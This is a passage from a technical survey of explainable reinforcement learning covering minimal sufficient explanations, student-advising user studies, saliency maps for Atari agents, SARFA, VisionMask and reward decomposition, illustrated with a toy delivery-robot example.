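Reward numbers are partly arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a positive number or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the optimal policy. Khan and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the MSE either, so a designer who sees a different explanation knows that something substantive in the model has changed.

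Poupart and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Every run lasts h steps, so the frequencies for each reward variable add up to h whatever the agent does. With K reward variables, adding c to every reward therefore adds c · K · h to the value of every action and to the guaranteed value of every possible explanation, so none of the comparisons change. For example, if we add 20 to each of the robot's outcome rewards, Recharge is worth 69, Deliver is worth 64 and the same two terms guarantee 67.

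The proof works only if the frequencies add up to the same total for every action. They do in a discounted problem with a fixed horizon, although the total is smaller than h. The robot example meets this condition because the robot waits in "idle" until the three steps are over. If a run ended as soon as the robot delivered its parcel, an added constant would reward it for taking longer, and the best action itself could change.

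The result also doesn't cover how a designer divides the reward into variables. Suppose we give delivery and stranding separate reward variables, with the same numbers as before. The worst case for the stranding variable is still −20 per step, so "not stranded", with 3 visits, now has the largest gain, 60. Together with "delivered", it again guarantees 7. The robot, its policy and all its Q-values are unchanged, but the explanation now includes that the robot won't get stranded. Since the method relies entirely on this division, a designer who wants a danger to show up in explanations should give it its own reward variable.

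### Short explanations in two applications

Khan and colleagues calculated MSEs for 182 states of the course-advising problem. One term was enough in 134 of them, and the other 48 needed two. Despite the problem's 117.4 million states, no explanation could need more than two terms, because there are two reward variables with two values each, and the lower value of each never has any gain.

Their other application is a better test. It is a system by Hoey and colleagues that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. The explanations are for a nurse or carer who wants to check whether a prompt makes sense. The original system has to infer the person's situation from uncertain observations, and Khan and colleagues simplified it by assuming that the state is known. The problem has 207,360 states and three reward variables with 19 values in total. In 382 randomly generated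 states, the explanations had these lengths:

| Terms in the MSE | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 142 | 94 | 119 | 2 | 25 |
| Second-best value as a share of the best | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

No explanation needed more than 6 of the 19 terms. The averages in the last row rise roughly with the length of the explanation, except at five terms, where the average comes from only two states. The rise makes sense because a close rival leaves less room for worst-case assumptions about the omitted terms.

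One of the handwashing explanations also shows how hard the numbers can be to interpret. In it, the system recommends doing nothing for now, partly because this is likely to lead to a state with no prompt "about 12.71 times". That figure is a discounted frequency. With a discount factor of 0.95, the frequencies over the 100-step run add up to only about 19.9, so 12.71 is nearly two thirds of the total. A carer who didn't know this might conclude that the system will prompt the person in the other 87 steps. Khan and colleagues accept that users may need to be told about the discount factor.

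### What the students thought

The team tested the course-advising explanations on 37 computer science students at Waterloo. Each student saw five recommendations with explanations, three from the program and two in the style of human advisors. The wording was friendlier than the raw templates. One explanation gave a 79% chance of completing six electives by the end of term 4B, "as high as any other combination of courses", and a 74% chance of covering the three areas. These figures can be given as percentages because a student can reach the end of the final term only once.

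The program's three explanations produced 111 ratings in total:

| Response | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Could understand the explanation without other information | 65 (59%) |
| Believed it was accurate | 84 (76%) |
| It gave extra information that helped with the decision | 79 (71%) |
| Would need information beyond the explanation | 77 (69%) |

Khan and colleagues attributed the last figure to the model. Students wanted it to consider their interests, career plans and course difficulty, and no explanation could supply factors that the recommendation had ignored. A few also asked how much data the probabilities were based on. The explanation didn't mention that they came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates.

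In 26 of the 111 cases, the student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in 9 of these the explanation changed the student's mind. This is some evidence that the explanations persuade people. But every recommendation came with an explanation, so we can't tell how many students would have changed their minds without one, or after reading one that only sounded like a reason. The study also didn't test whether students understood the program well enough to predict its advice or notice a bad recommendation.

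When asked to compare the program's explanations with the advisors', most students preferred to have both.

| | Program's alone | Advisor's alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| Most trustworthy | 16% | 38% | 46% |

Of the 37 students, 24 found the advisors' explanations easiest to understand. Khan and colleagues had expected this, because their templates are the same for every subject, while an advisor can talk about courses and careers. They also showed the explanations to undergraduate advisors, who found the probabilities useful for checking their ideas about which courses were hard. The advisors thought the explanations would help struggling students focus on requirements they might fail to meet, and that students concerned about their grades would also appreciate them.

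Students repeatedly asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so the team extended the program to compare the two. It takes the terms in the recommended action's MSE and fills in the same sentences for the student's preferred action. For the robot, the comparison would be 2 visits against 2 for "neither delivered nor stranded", and 1 visit against 0.8 for "delivered". Khan and colleagues hold that the comparison shows why the recommended action is better, since its guaranteed value is higher than the other action's Q-value. The inequality is correct, but the program still selects the terms from the recommended action alone. A reader would see a small improvement in the chance of delivery and learn nothing about the risk of stranding, which makes up most of the difference between the actions. Comparing all five terms in the robot's table would have been more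 informative.

### Arguments for people who dislike probabilities

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, at the University of Kentucky, took a different approach to the same task of advising students in their 2011 paper, *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*. Their system writes a paragraph of ordinary English. They call this paragraph an argument, meaning that it tries to convince someone, and use "explanation" for a discussion of why something is true when both sides already agree that it is. They thought that covering enough of the expected reward, as the MSE does, would convince people who understand probabilistic planning but not the average student.

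The system generates part of the explanation from the MDP. It considers what the student might do next term and how much the value of each option depends on what the student does now. Let V₂(s, a₁, a₂) be the expected reward for taking action a₁ now and a₂ next, then following the policy. For each possible next action a, the system compares V₂(s, π(s), a) with V₂(s, b, a) for every alternative b to the recommended action π(s). It counts how many alternatives give a higher value, and builds its sentence around the next actions with the lowest counts. If no alternative gives a higher value, the text says that the recommended course will "best prepare" the student for that next one. In the paper's example, a programming course best prepares the student for software engineering and discrete mathematics. It also prepares the student for an algorithms course, although one alternative would be better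 preparation.

This works nicely for the robot. Recharging now and delivering next is worth 9. Delivering now is worth 4, and after that there is nothing left for the next action to change. So Recharge best prepares the robot for Deliver. This simple sentence gives the purpose of recharging, which neither the MSE nor a relevant variable provides, although it doesn't show what could go wrong without it. (The robot is outside the range of problems for which Dodson and colleagues make general claims. They restrict those to non-negative rewards, because gains and losses that cancel out within two steps can defeat the method.)

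They deliberately limited explanations to the next decision because research on human choice suggests that people give much more weight to near rewards than the discounting in an MDP does. The explanations therefore present a long-term plan through its short-term benefits. An explanation will describe a course as preparation for next term even if the course is worth taking mainly for something several years away. In rare cases the method fails to support the policy's action, and the system states only that the action has the greatest expected reward.

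The rest of the paragraph comes from the records of 955 earlier students. For instance, a student may read that those with an A or B in introductory programming are more likely to get an A or B in the recommended course. The system uses only facts about the current student that go with better grades than average, so a student with one encouraging sign and one discouraging sign would read only about the encouraging one. The statistics may be true, but the system selects them for their effect on the reader, and they play no part in choosing the course. This part of the paragraph is therefore weaker evidence than an MSE of why the program recommended the course.

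Dodson and colleagues had tried the system only informally at that point. Khan (2013), in *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, reports that they later compared it with the MSE and found that users accepted the system's natural-language explanations more readily. Khan responds that the two methods have different goals. An MSE is meant for a rational reader who wants to check whether the model is right, especially its transition probabilities. He notes that if user acceptance were the goal, one could exploit people's biases, for example by comparing the recommendation with extreme alternatives or adding irrelevant information. Those tactics would serve an expert looking for mistakes badly.

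In *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, Mattei, Dodson and colleagues surveyed 65 students in introductory computer science courses, 130 in introductory psychology courses and 10 advisors. The students read advice that the system had generated for two fictional students. Between 75% and 80% of each student group said they considered how past students had done, or how a course would prepare them for later ones, when choosing their own courses. Fewer than 8% of the computer science group and none of the psychology group wanted more numbers. About 40% of the computer science group and half of the psychology group wanted to work through "what if" scenarios, which is close to what the Waterloo students had asked for.

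The advisors were less keen. They rated the advice as generally correct, with a median of 4 out of 5, but 7 of the 10 said they would rarely or never use the system or recommend it to students. Seven also ranked comparisons with past students as the least important part of advising, although many students wanted them. Like the Waterloo study, the survey measured what people liked and would use, but not whether they had understood the policy.

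### What the method needs to know

To calculate occupancy frequencies, a program needs the transition probabilities and has to follow the policy forward from the current state. An agent that stores only Q-values can't supply those probabilities. The explaining program therefore has to look ahead, which the agent didn't do when it chose the action, and it needs a model of the world that the agent may never have had. Khan and colleagues left problems with unknown probabilities and rewards to future work. They also acknowledge that an MSE relies on the given model and can't show that the model's probabilities or rewards are correct.

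The method also can't explain an action that isn't optimal, because it works by proving optimality. No set of terms can guarantee such an action more than the best action's Q-value, so a sufficient explanation doesn't exist. The same is true when two actions are exactly tied. Khan and colleagues worked with policies that a planning program had solved exactly, so this rarely mattered to them, but a trained network makes mistakes. If the robot's network chose Deliver with a low battery, the algorithm would add every term and reach a value of only 4, less than the 9 that recharging would give. An engineer would learn that the action was wrong according to the model, but not why the network chose it.

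## From 2016: saliency maps of what the network responds to

By the mid-2010s, the best-known reinforcement-learning agents learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen, so they had no named variables that an explanation could mention. One of them, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes in the last four frames as grey images of 84 × 84 pixels and outputs a Q-value for each joystick action. Its state is a list of 28,224 brightness values, and the same pixel can be part of the ball in one frame and part of the background in the next.

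Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the techniques of Elizalde, Khan and Dodson assume an exact MDP and a policy that works on meaningful features. An agent that learns from pixels has neither, and naming the pixel that matters most wouldn't explain its decision.

Researchers borrowed the saliency map from image classification. A program shades the input image according to how strongly one of the network's outputs depends on each part, and the viewer recognises the shaded part as a ball or a car. Making a map requires choosing an output and a way to measure how much it depends on the input. The output could be the value of the state, the Q-value of the chosen action, or the scores of all the actions. For the delivery robot, this choice determines which variable ranks highest.

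### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015; presented at a conference in 2016) applied this method, taken from work on classifiers, to an agent.

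Their duelling network has two branches. One estimates the value V(s) of the state, and the other estimates the advantage A(s, a), which measures how good an action is compared with the others. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − the average of A(s, b) over all actions b

Wang and colleagues drew one map for each branch, using the sizes of the gradients of V and of A for the best action. Their example was the racing game Enduro, in which the player must overtake other cars without hitting them. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank when the road ahead was empty, but highlighted any car immediately in front. They explained that the choice of action makes practically no difference until a collision is imminent.

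The two branches are useful for explanation because most of a Q-value can be unrelated to the choice between actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that a trained agent's Q-values for the best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04 on average, while the average value of a state was about 15. A map of the best action's Q-value would mostly show why the state is worth about 15, rather than why the agent prefers that action by 0.04.

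Gradients also describe only very small changes. Suppose the delivery robot's battery level b could be any number from 0 (low) to 1 (high), and Q(Deliver) rose linearly with b from 4 to 10 while Q(Recharge) stayed at 9. V would stay at 9 until b reached 5/6, so its gradient at b = 0 would be zero, although a full battery would raise V to 10.

Greydanus and colleagues also objected that following a gradient tends to lead to images that could never occur in the game. They thought this was why gradient maps were hard to read.

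### Blurring a patch of the picture

Another way to find out whether part of a picture matters is to change it and run the network again. Covering it with a grey square removes information but also adds new edges and colours, which might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that it has found an elephant. Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch instead. If I is the current frame and B is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

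I′ = I · (1 − M) + B · M

where M is a mask that is largest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. In the tennis-like game Pong, blurring the ball smears it out, so the network has less exact information about where it is.

They studied agents with one network that outputs both a policy and an estimate of V. They call these parts the actor and the critic. Each part gets its own map:

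S_policy = ½ · ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S_value = ½ · (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here u is the list of logits, the numbers that the network turns into action probabilities. The double bars mean that we square the change in each logit and add the squares. The program repeats the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 times for a frame of 80 × 80 pixels.

The best-known result comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and scores quickly by bouncing between the bricks and the ceiling. Greydanus and colleagues found that the far left of the wall suddenly became salient and stayed so until the agent finished the tunnel. They had expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game. They describe this sudden change as the agent entering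 a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

However, the tunnel appeared in the critic's map, while the actor's map mostly highlighted the ball and the paddle. The maps are therefore evidence that the tunnel site affects how much reward the network expects, but much weaker evidence that it affects where the paddle goes. Someone who saw only the critic's map could easily take the tunnel for the reason the paddle moved.

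In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But as the ball approached, the actor's map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had found a fixed series of movements that beats this opponent, which is completely predictable.

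That may be right, but the method blurs only the current frame. These agents have a memory, which still contains the ball's position from earlier, unblurred frames, so a ball that isn't salient in this frame may still influence the action. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters. In a preliminary experiment, they shrank the numbers in the agent's memory by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle.

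In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, it wasn't clear from watching the agent play whether it aimed at individual aliens or fired at the group. Saliency maps suggested that it aimed at individual aliens, because one alien became salient to the actor and then, as the shot approached, to the critic.

The maps also helped with weak agents. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts they needed to avoid. This led the team to check the rewards and find that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero rather than a direct penalty.

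In one experiment, they knew in advance what a map should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that revealed an expert agent's most likely action, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints, so they had to use the game itself. The team couldn't tell the two kinds of agents apart by how they played, but their maps clearly differed, and the maps of the agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels.

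This shows that the method can detect a strong dependence on one part of the screen. It doesn't test the explanations that people draw from ordinary maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that these explanations are often subjective and impossible to falsify.

### Removing an object

A shaded patch may cover several things at once. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore measured the influence of whole objects. Their program finds objects by sliding small template pictures, such as one of a ghost, across the frame and marking where they match. It then paints over one object with the background colour and runs the network again. The object's score is

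w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where a is the action the agent chose. Iyer and colleagues call an object with a positive score "good", because the agent expects more reward when it is there, and one with a negative score "bad". In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent turned right. A gradient map showed only a vague region, while the object map shaded individual objects by their influence.

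Someone has to supply the templates, much as someone had to list the variables before the agent's designers switched to pixels, and an object without a template can't appear in the explanation. The score is also close to the utility rule, except that it uses the chosen action's Q-value instead of V and the only alteration is "absent". It has the same weakness, because an object can change the Q-values of all the actions equally. A ghost that makes every direction more dangerous by the same amount is "bad" but doesn't explain why the agent turned right rather than left.

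### Tracing an output back to the pixels

The methods so far ask how an output would change. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output that the network actually produced. Each pixel p gets a relevance R_p, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output. The program starts at the output and works backwards, and each neuron j passes its relevance on to the neurons that feed into it. Neuron i receives

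R_i = Σ ( z_ij / Σ z_kj ) · R_j

where z_ij is how much neuron i contributed to neuron j. The first sum runs over every neuron j that i feeds into, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons k that feed into j. If a neuron has a relevance of 9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 6 and 3.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to DQN agents, starting from the output for the action with the highest Q-value. They counted only positive contributions. They needed a different rule for the first layer, because a black pixel has the value zero, so it contributes nothing and would never receive any relevance.

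They also found the tunnel strategy in Breakout. Early in a game, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and the paddle became relevant only briefly as the ball came down towards it. Later, relevance gathered on the column of bricks where the agent was digging the tunnel, and then stayed in the space above the wall even while the ball was below the wall. They followed six training runs, measuring an object's relevance as the average over its pixels divided by the average over the whole frame. In the first phase of training, the agent was learning to control the ball. The paddle then gained relevance as the agent learned to aim, and the corners where it dug tunnels gained relevance last.

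Lapuschkin and colleagues also found the tunnel, using a different method and a different kind of agent, which helps confirm the earlier result. But they traced back a whole Q-value, which includes all the reward the agent expects regardless of its next action, so their maps leave the same doubt about whether the tunnel influenced any single movement.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also got a surprising result in Video Pinball, where relevance concentrated on the ball and on parts of the table that score points, with practically none on the flippers. This led them to look at the games, where anyone can see that the agent never used the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. It sent the ball past one scoring element four times, which earns an extra ball, and then moved it to another element, where it could go on scoring indefinitely. While the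 agent was making the four passes, the icons at the bottom of the screen that count them were also relevant.

Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes two changes to LRP that he and two colleagues first published in 2019. One adapts LRP to duelling networks by dividing the relevance between the two branches in proportion to their positive contributions. If the delivery robot had such a network, its value branch would output 6.5, the average of the Q-values 9 and 4, and its advantage branch would add the other 2.5 for Recharge. Nearly three quarters of the relevance would then go back through the value branch and show how good the situation is rather than why recharging is better. Huber colours the two parts differently so viewers can tell them apart.

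The other change makes the maps less cluttered. In the convolutional layers, which process the picture, each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most. In an Enduro frame, ordinary LRP highlighted the cars and the edge of the road, while the new version highlighted only the cars just ahead. Hiding relevance below a threshold can produce a similar map, but each game needs a different threshold. One that worked for Space Invaders removed the player's position from the map of a Pac-Man frame.

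Huber also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to check whether the maps would change. They did, but randomizing the last layers had too little effect, so the maps don't distinguish well between actions. This is a serious drawback for explaining why the agent chose a particular action.

### One robot, several answers

The delivery robot has only three inputs, so we can treat each one as a patch of the picture and alter it. As before, the battery is low, the corridor is clear and the light is on, and the robot recharges. We can turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value.

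| Output | Now | Battery becomes high | Corridor becomes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Q(Recharge) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Q(Deliver) | 4 | 10 | −5 |
| Q(Recharge) − Q(Deliver) | 5 | −1 | 11 |
| Softmax probability of Recharge | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.99998 |

Switching the light off changes none of these numbers, so every map leaves it blank.

Iyer and colleagues map the Q-value of the chosen action, which here is Q(Recharge). The map gives the corridor a score of +3 and marks the battery as completely irrelevant. That is accurate for Q(Recharge), but the battery determines the action entirely through its effect on Q(Deliver), which a map of the chosen action's Q-value can't show.

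A map of V favours the corridor as well. With the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, the battery scores 0.5 and the corridor 4.5.

The gap between the two actions is closer to what we want to explain. But altering one variable raises the gap by 6, and altering the other lowers it by 6. Gradient maps and the squared scores show only the size of the change, so they would shade the two variables equally.

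The policy map seems to be the natural choice for explaining an action. Greydanus and colleagues compare logits rather than probabilities because this gave sharper pictures, but the resulting map partly reflects a feature of the network that makes no difference to what the agent does. If the robot's logits were its Q-values, the battery would score 18 and the corridor 45. A second network that subtracts the average of the two logits from each of them in every state would produce the same probabilities and so behave identically, but the battery and the corridor would each score 9. With probabilities in the same formula, the battery scores 0.52 and the corridor practically nothing.

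### Effects specific to the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this problem with a method called SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution". They illustrate it with a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and a rook. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but the methods of Greydanus and Iyer highlight it because removing it would greatly reduce the value of the position. A policy map also highlights a black pawn, because removing it would improve a different bishop move and so change the policy as a whole.

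SARFA has a separate test for each kind of mistake. It first converts the Q-values into softmax probabilities P and measures how much an alteration of the state from s to s′ lowers the probability of the chosen action â:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If the alteration lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, as removing the queen roughly does, the probabilities stay the same and Δp is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity.

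The second test looks only at the other actions. SARFA calculates a softmax over them before and after the alteration, and compares the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are the same. The result is

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. This is the test for relevance, and it is meant to remove the pawn. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

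S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

The robot has only one other action, whose share among "the other actions" is always 1, so D is 0 and K is 1. For the battery, Δp = 0.993 − 0.269 = 0.724, and S = 0.84. For the corridor, Δp is slightly negative (−0.007). Puri and colleagues intend scores to lie between 0 and 1, so we can count the corridor's score as 0. The light also scores 0. SARFA identifies the battery as the reason for recharging, as the policy rule did. But it gives the clear corridor the same score as the light, while the robot's Shapley values showed a difference between them.

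The score depends on the units of the reward. If we divided all the robot's rewards by 10, the robot would behave exactly as before, but the battery's score would fall from 0.84 to 0.26. Khan and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling doesn't change an MSE.

The relevance test can also lower the score of a variable that is a real reason for the action. Suppose the robot has a third action, handing the parcel to a colleague for a fixed reward of 7. In the state being explained, recharging is still best, at 9, against 7 for handing the parcel over and 4 for delivering it. If the battery were high, the robot would deliver, for 10. If the corridor were blocked, it would hand the parcel over, because recharging would be worth only 6. Either variable can therefore change the action on its own, and Δp is almost the same for both.

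| Variable | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Corridor | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The battery gets half the corridor's score because it affects the choice by making a rival action worse. Changing the battery reverses the ranking of Deliver and the handover, and this lowers K, which is meant to filter out irrelevant features. Puri and colleagues intend this reduction for cases like the chess pawn, which merely improves another move. But the danger of an alternative is an ordinary reason for choosing an action, and SARFA understates it whenever there are at least two alternatives.

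To compare methods on more than single pictures, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles that each have one correct move. Three strong players marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and disagreements were settled by majority vote. SARFA's scores matched the players' choices better than the other two methods' scores did, and the harmonic mean worked better than either part alone or other ways of combining them. As with Elizalde's power-plant expert, this test measures agreement with people's reasons for a move, which may differ from the program's.

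The chess program was Stockfish, which searches continuations before it moves. SARFA works on Stockfish because the method needs only Q-values, which can come from any source. For Atari agents that do not search, Puri and colleagues show example pictures from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, in which SARFA's maps cover smaller areas than those of Greydanus and colleagues.

### Learning a mask for each action

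Blurring or removing one thing at a time misses effects that depend on several things together, and the rules that alter one variable have the same problem. Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, argue that this makes perturbation maps unfaithful. The agent might well choose another action if we hid everything except the regions that such a map highlights.

Their method, VisionMask, trains a second network to produce maps that pass this test. For each frame it outputs one mask per possible action, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A program keeps the pixels with high numbers, replaces the others with the game's plain background, and shows the result to the agent, whose own weights stay fixed. It also makes the reverse picture, which hides what the mask keeps. Training pursues four aims:

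- With the chosen action's mask, the agent should still prefer that action.
- The masks for the other actions should give the chosen action less support than its own mask does.
- The reverse pictures should leave the agent undecided, with equal probabilities for all actions.
- The masks should stay close to a set small size, since a mask that kept the whole picture would trivially meet the first aim.

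VisionMask therefore explains the choice itself. The second aim makes the explanation contrastive, because the network must also learn what supports each of the other actions. Zuo and colleagues expect this to be especially useful for agents, because an agent's second-best action is often almost as likely as its best, whereas a good image classifier gives wrong labels a probability near zero.

To try this on the robot, we have to decide what value a hidden variable takes. Suppose a hidden battery counts as high and a hidden corridor as clear. The mask for Recharge then has to keep the battery, because hiding it would make the robot deliver, and the mask for Deliver has to hide it. Together, the masks show that the battery decides between the actions. But if a hidden battery counts as low, hiding it changes nothing, and training does not favor including it in the mask. Zuo and colleagues tried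 several replacement values and got the best results with the background, which in a video game usually means that an object is absent. A battery has no such neutral value. The third aim cannot be met either, since a robot with a hidden battery is still treated as having a high or a low one.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods, including SARFA and the blurring method, in six environments ranging from Super Mario Bros. to a driving simulator. They report that VisionMask was the most faithful. But they had trained it to keep the agent's choice unchanged when only the highlighted pixels remain, so it had an advantage on any measure that tests this. It also has to be trained separately for each agent and, like the networks that estimate Shapley values, can make errors of its own.

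More recent work has used saliency for purposes other than explaining single decisions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the field for using saliency maps mostly for exploratory analysis, with little systematic measurement. It tracks how an agent's saliency patterns develop during training, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for Breakout. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses saliency maps to train the agent. The program calculates the gradient of Q with respect to each pixel, keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients, and uses the masked picture to teach the agent's network which regions of the screen matter. Since no person needs to look at the map, it does not have to be understandable to people.

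## From 2018: splitting the expected reward into meaningful parts

A saliency map shows what a network responds to, but not what the agent stands to gain or lose by its action. A Q-value combines the expected gains and losses into one number. If the delivery robot expects +10 for a delivery and −1 for recharging, the Q-value gives only the total, 9. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. The designer labels every reward with a type, such as "delivery" or "charging", and the agent learns one Q-value for each type.

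### An idea from faster learning

Researchers first split rewards to make learning easier. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward. Every subagent sends its Q-values for each available action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. A subagent may need only a few of the state variables, which can make its learning problem much smaller.

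*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. Its network, HRA, has separate outputs for each type of reward. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits, which could lie in any of ten places on a grid. An ordinary Q-value depends on all the fruits at once, while the Q-value for one fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is there. HRA did clearly better on this task than a DQN with the same network.

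Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) were the first to use the split for explanation, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They worked on programs in which the programmer leaves some choices to reinforcement learning. In their example, an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random and ends the game. The Q-values show that moving right is best, but not which fruit the agent is heading for or whether lightning makes the other directions dangerous. Erwig and colleagues therefore used nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning.

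At each step, the agent receives one reward of every type c, and the ordinary reward is their sum:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

The component Q-value Q_c(s, a) is the total reward of type c that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy π afterwards. The components add up to the ordinary Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · Σ_c R_c ] = Σ_c E[ Σ_t γ^t · R_c ] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

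The reward types have to add up to the total reward, but this doesn't restrict the designer much because each type can depend on the state in any way, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) note in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

For the delivery robot, we use three types: delivery, stranding and charging. With a low battery and a clear corridor, the components are:

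| Action | Delivery | Stranding | Charging | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 10 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Deliver | 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The sums are the earlier Q-values. This equality holds only if every component describes the same policy, and some learning methods do not meet this condition.

### Three learning rules

An agent that learns from experience starts with rough Q-values and corrects them after every step. Suppose that it took action a in state s, received a reward r_c of each type and arrived in state s′. It then moves each Q_c(s, a) a little closer to the target

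r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)

where a′ is one of the actions available in s′. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare three rules that differ only in how they choose a′.

| Rule | Action a′ in the target | Policy whose value Q_c approaches |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the largest Q_c | A different policy for each type, which pursues only that type |
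| Decomposed SARSA | The action that the agent takes next | The training policy, including its random exploration |
| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the largest sum of components | The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the largest sum |

Under HRA, each component shows how much reward of one type the agent could collect if it pursued nothing else. The components describe different policies, so their sum is generally too high, and there may be no policy that achieves it. Russell and Zimdars had already reported that subagents that learn this way behave badly together. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the sum generally doesn't lead to an optimal policy, but accepted this to make learning easier.

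HRA makes a mistake when the delivery robot has a high battery, a blocked corridor and three steps left:

| Action and rule | Delivery | Stranding | Charging | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, HRA or drQ | 9 | −2 | 0 | 7 |
| Recharge, HRA | 9 | 0 | −1 | 8 |
| Recharge, drQ | 9 | −2 | −1 | 6 |

After recharging, the robot can expect 9 from deliveries only if it delivers at the next step, and it can be sure of avoiding the stranding penalty only if it doesn't. HRA counts both benefits, so the robot recharges a full battery and loses 1 point.

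Van Seijen and colleagues also tried components that assume the agent always acts at random. These do add up, because they all describe the same random policy, and they gave HRA its best results in the fruit task. They wouldn't work for the delivery robot in the state we have been explaining. Recharge would be worth only 3.25 if the robot acted at random afterwards, so a robot that used these components to choose would deliver with a low battery.

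Russell and Zimdars recommended a decomposed form of SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), a standard learning rule, because its components all describe one policy and so add up correctly. But that policy includes the random actions that an agent must take in training to find out what they lead to, and that it usually stops taking afterwards. If the robot picked its action at random one time in ten, SARSA's components for Recharge would be 9.5, 0 and about −1.05. These values include the chance that the robot will pointlessly recharge again, which the trained robot never does. Exploring less isn't a good solution, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent can learn these only by trying them.

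Decomposed Q-learning, or drQ, avoids both problems. It finds the action in s′ with the largest total and uses that action in the target of every component, whatever the agent does next. The components therefore approach the values of the greedy policy, even while the agent is exploring. For the robot, they approach the exact numbers in the first table. The rule came from earlier work on teams of cooperating agents, but nobody had proved that it gives correct components.

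Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each drQ component converges, with probability 1, to the corresponding component Q-value of the optimal policy. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must keep updating every action in every state, and the corrections must shrink at a suitable rate. The standard proof relies on every update drawing the estimates closer together in a fixed way. It doesn't carry over directly, because the target for one component depends on an action that all the components select jointly, and this action can change early in learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the updates do draw the estimates together in this way after a finite number of steps.

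The theorem covers only agents that store a separate number for every state, action and type in a table. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same target in a version of the DQN where each type has its own output and the types may share the first layers of the network. They have no proof for this version. Correcting a network's value for one state also changes its values for other states, so the components have to be checked in some other way.

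### Comparing two actions

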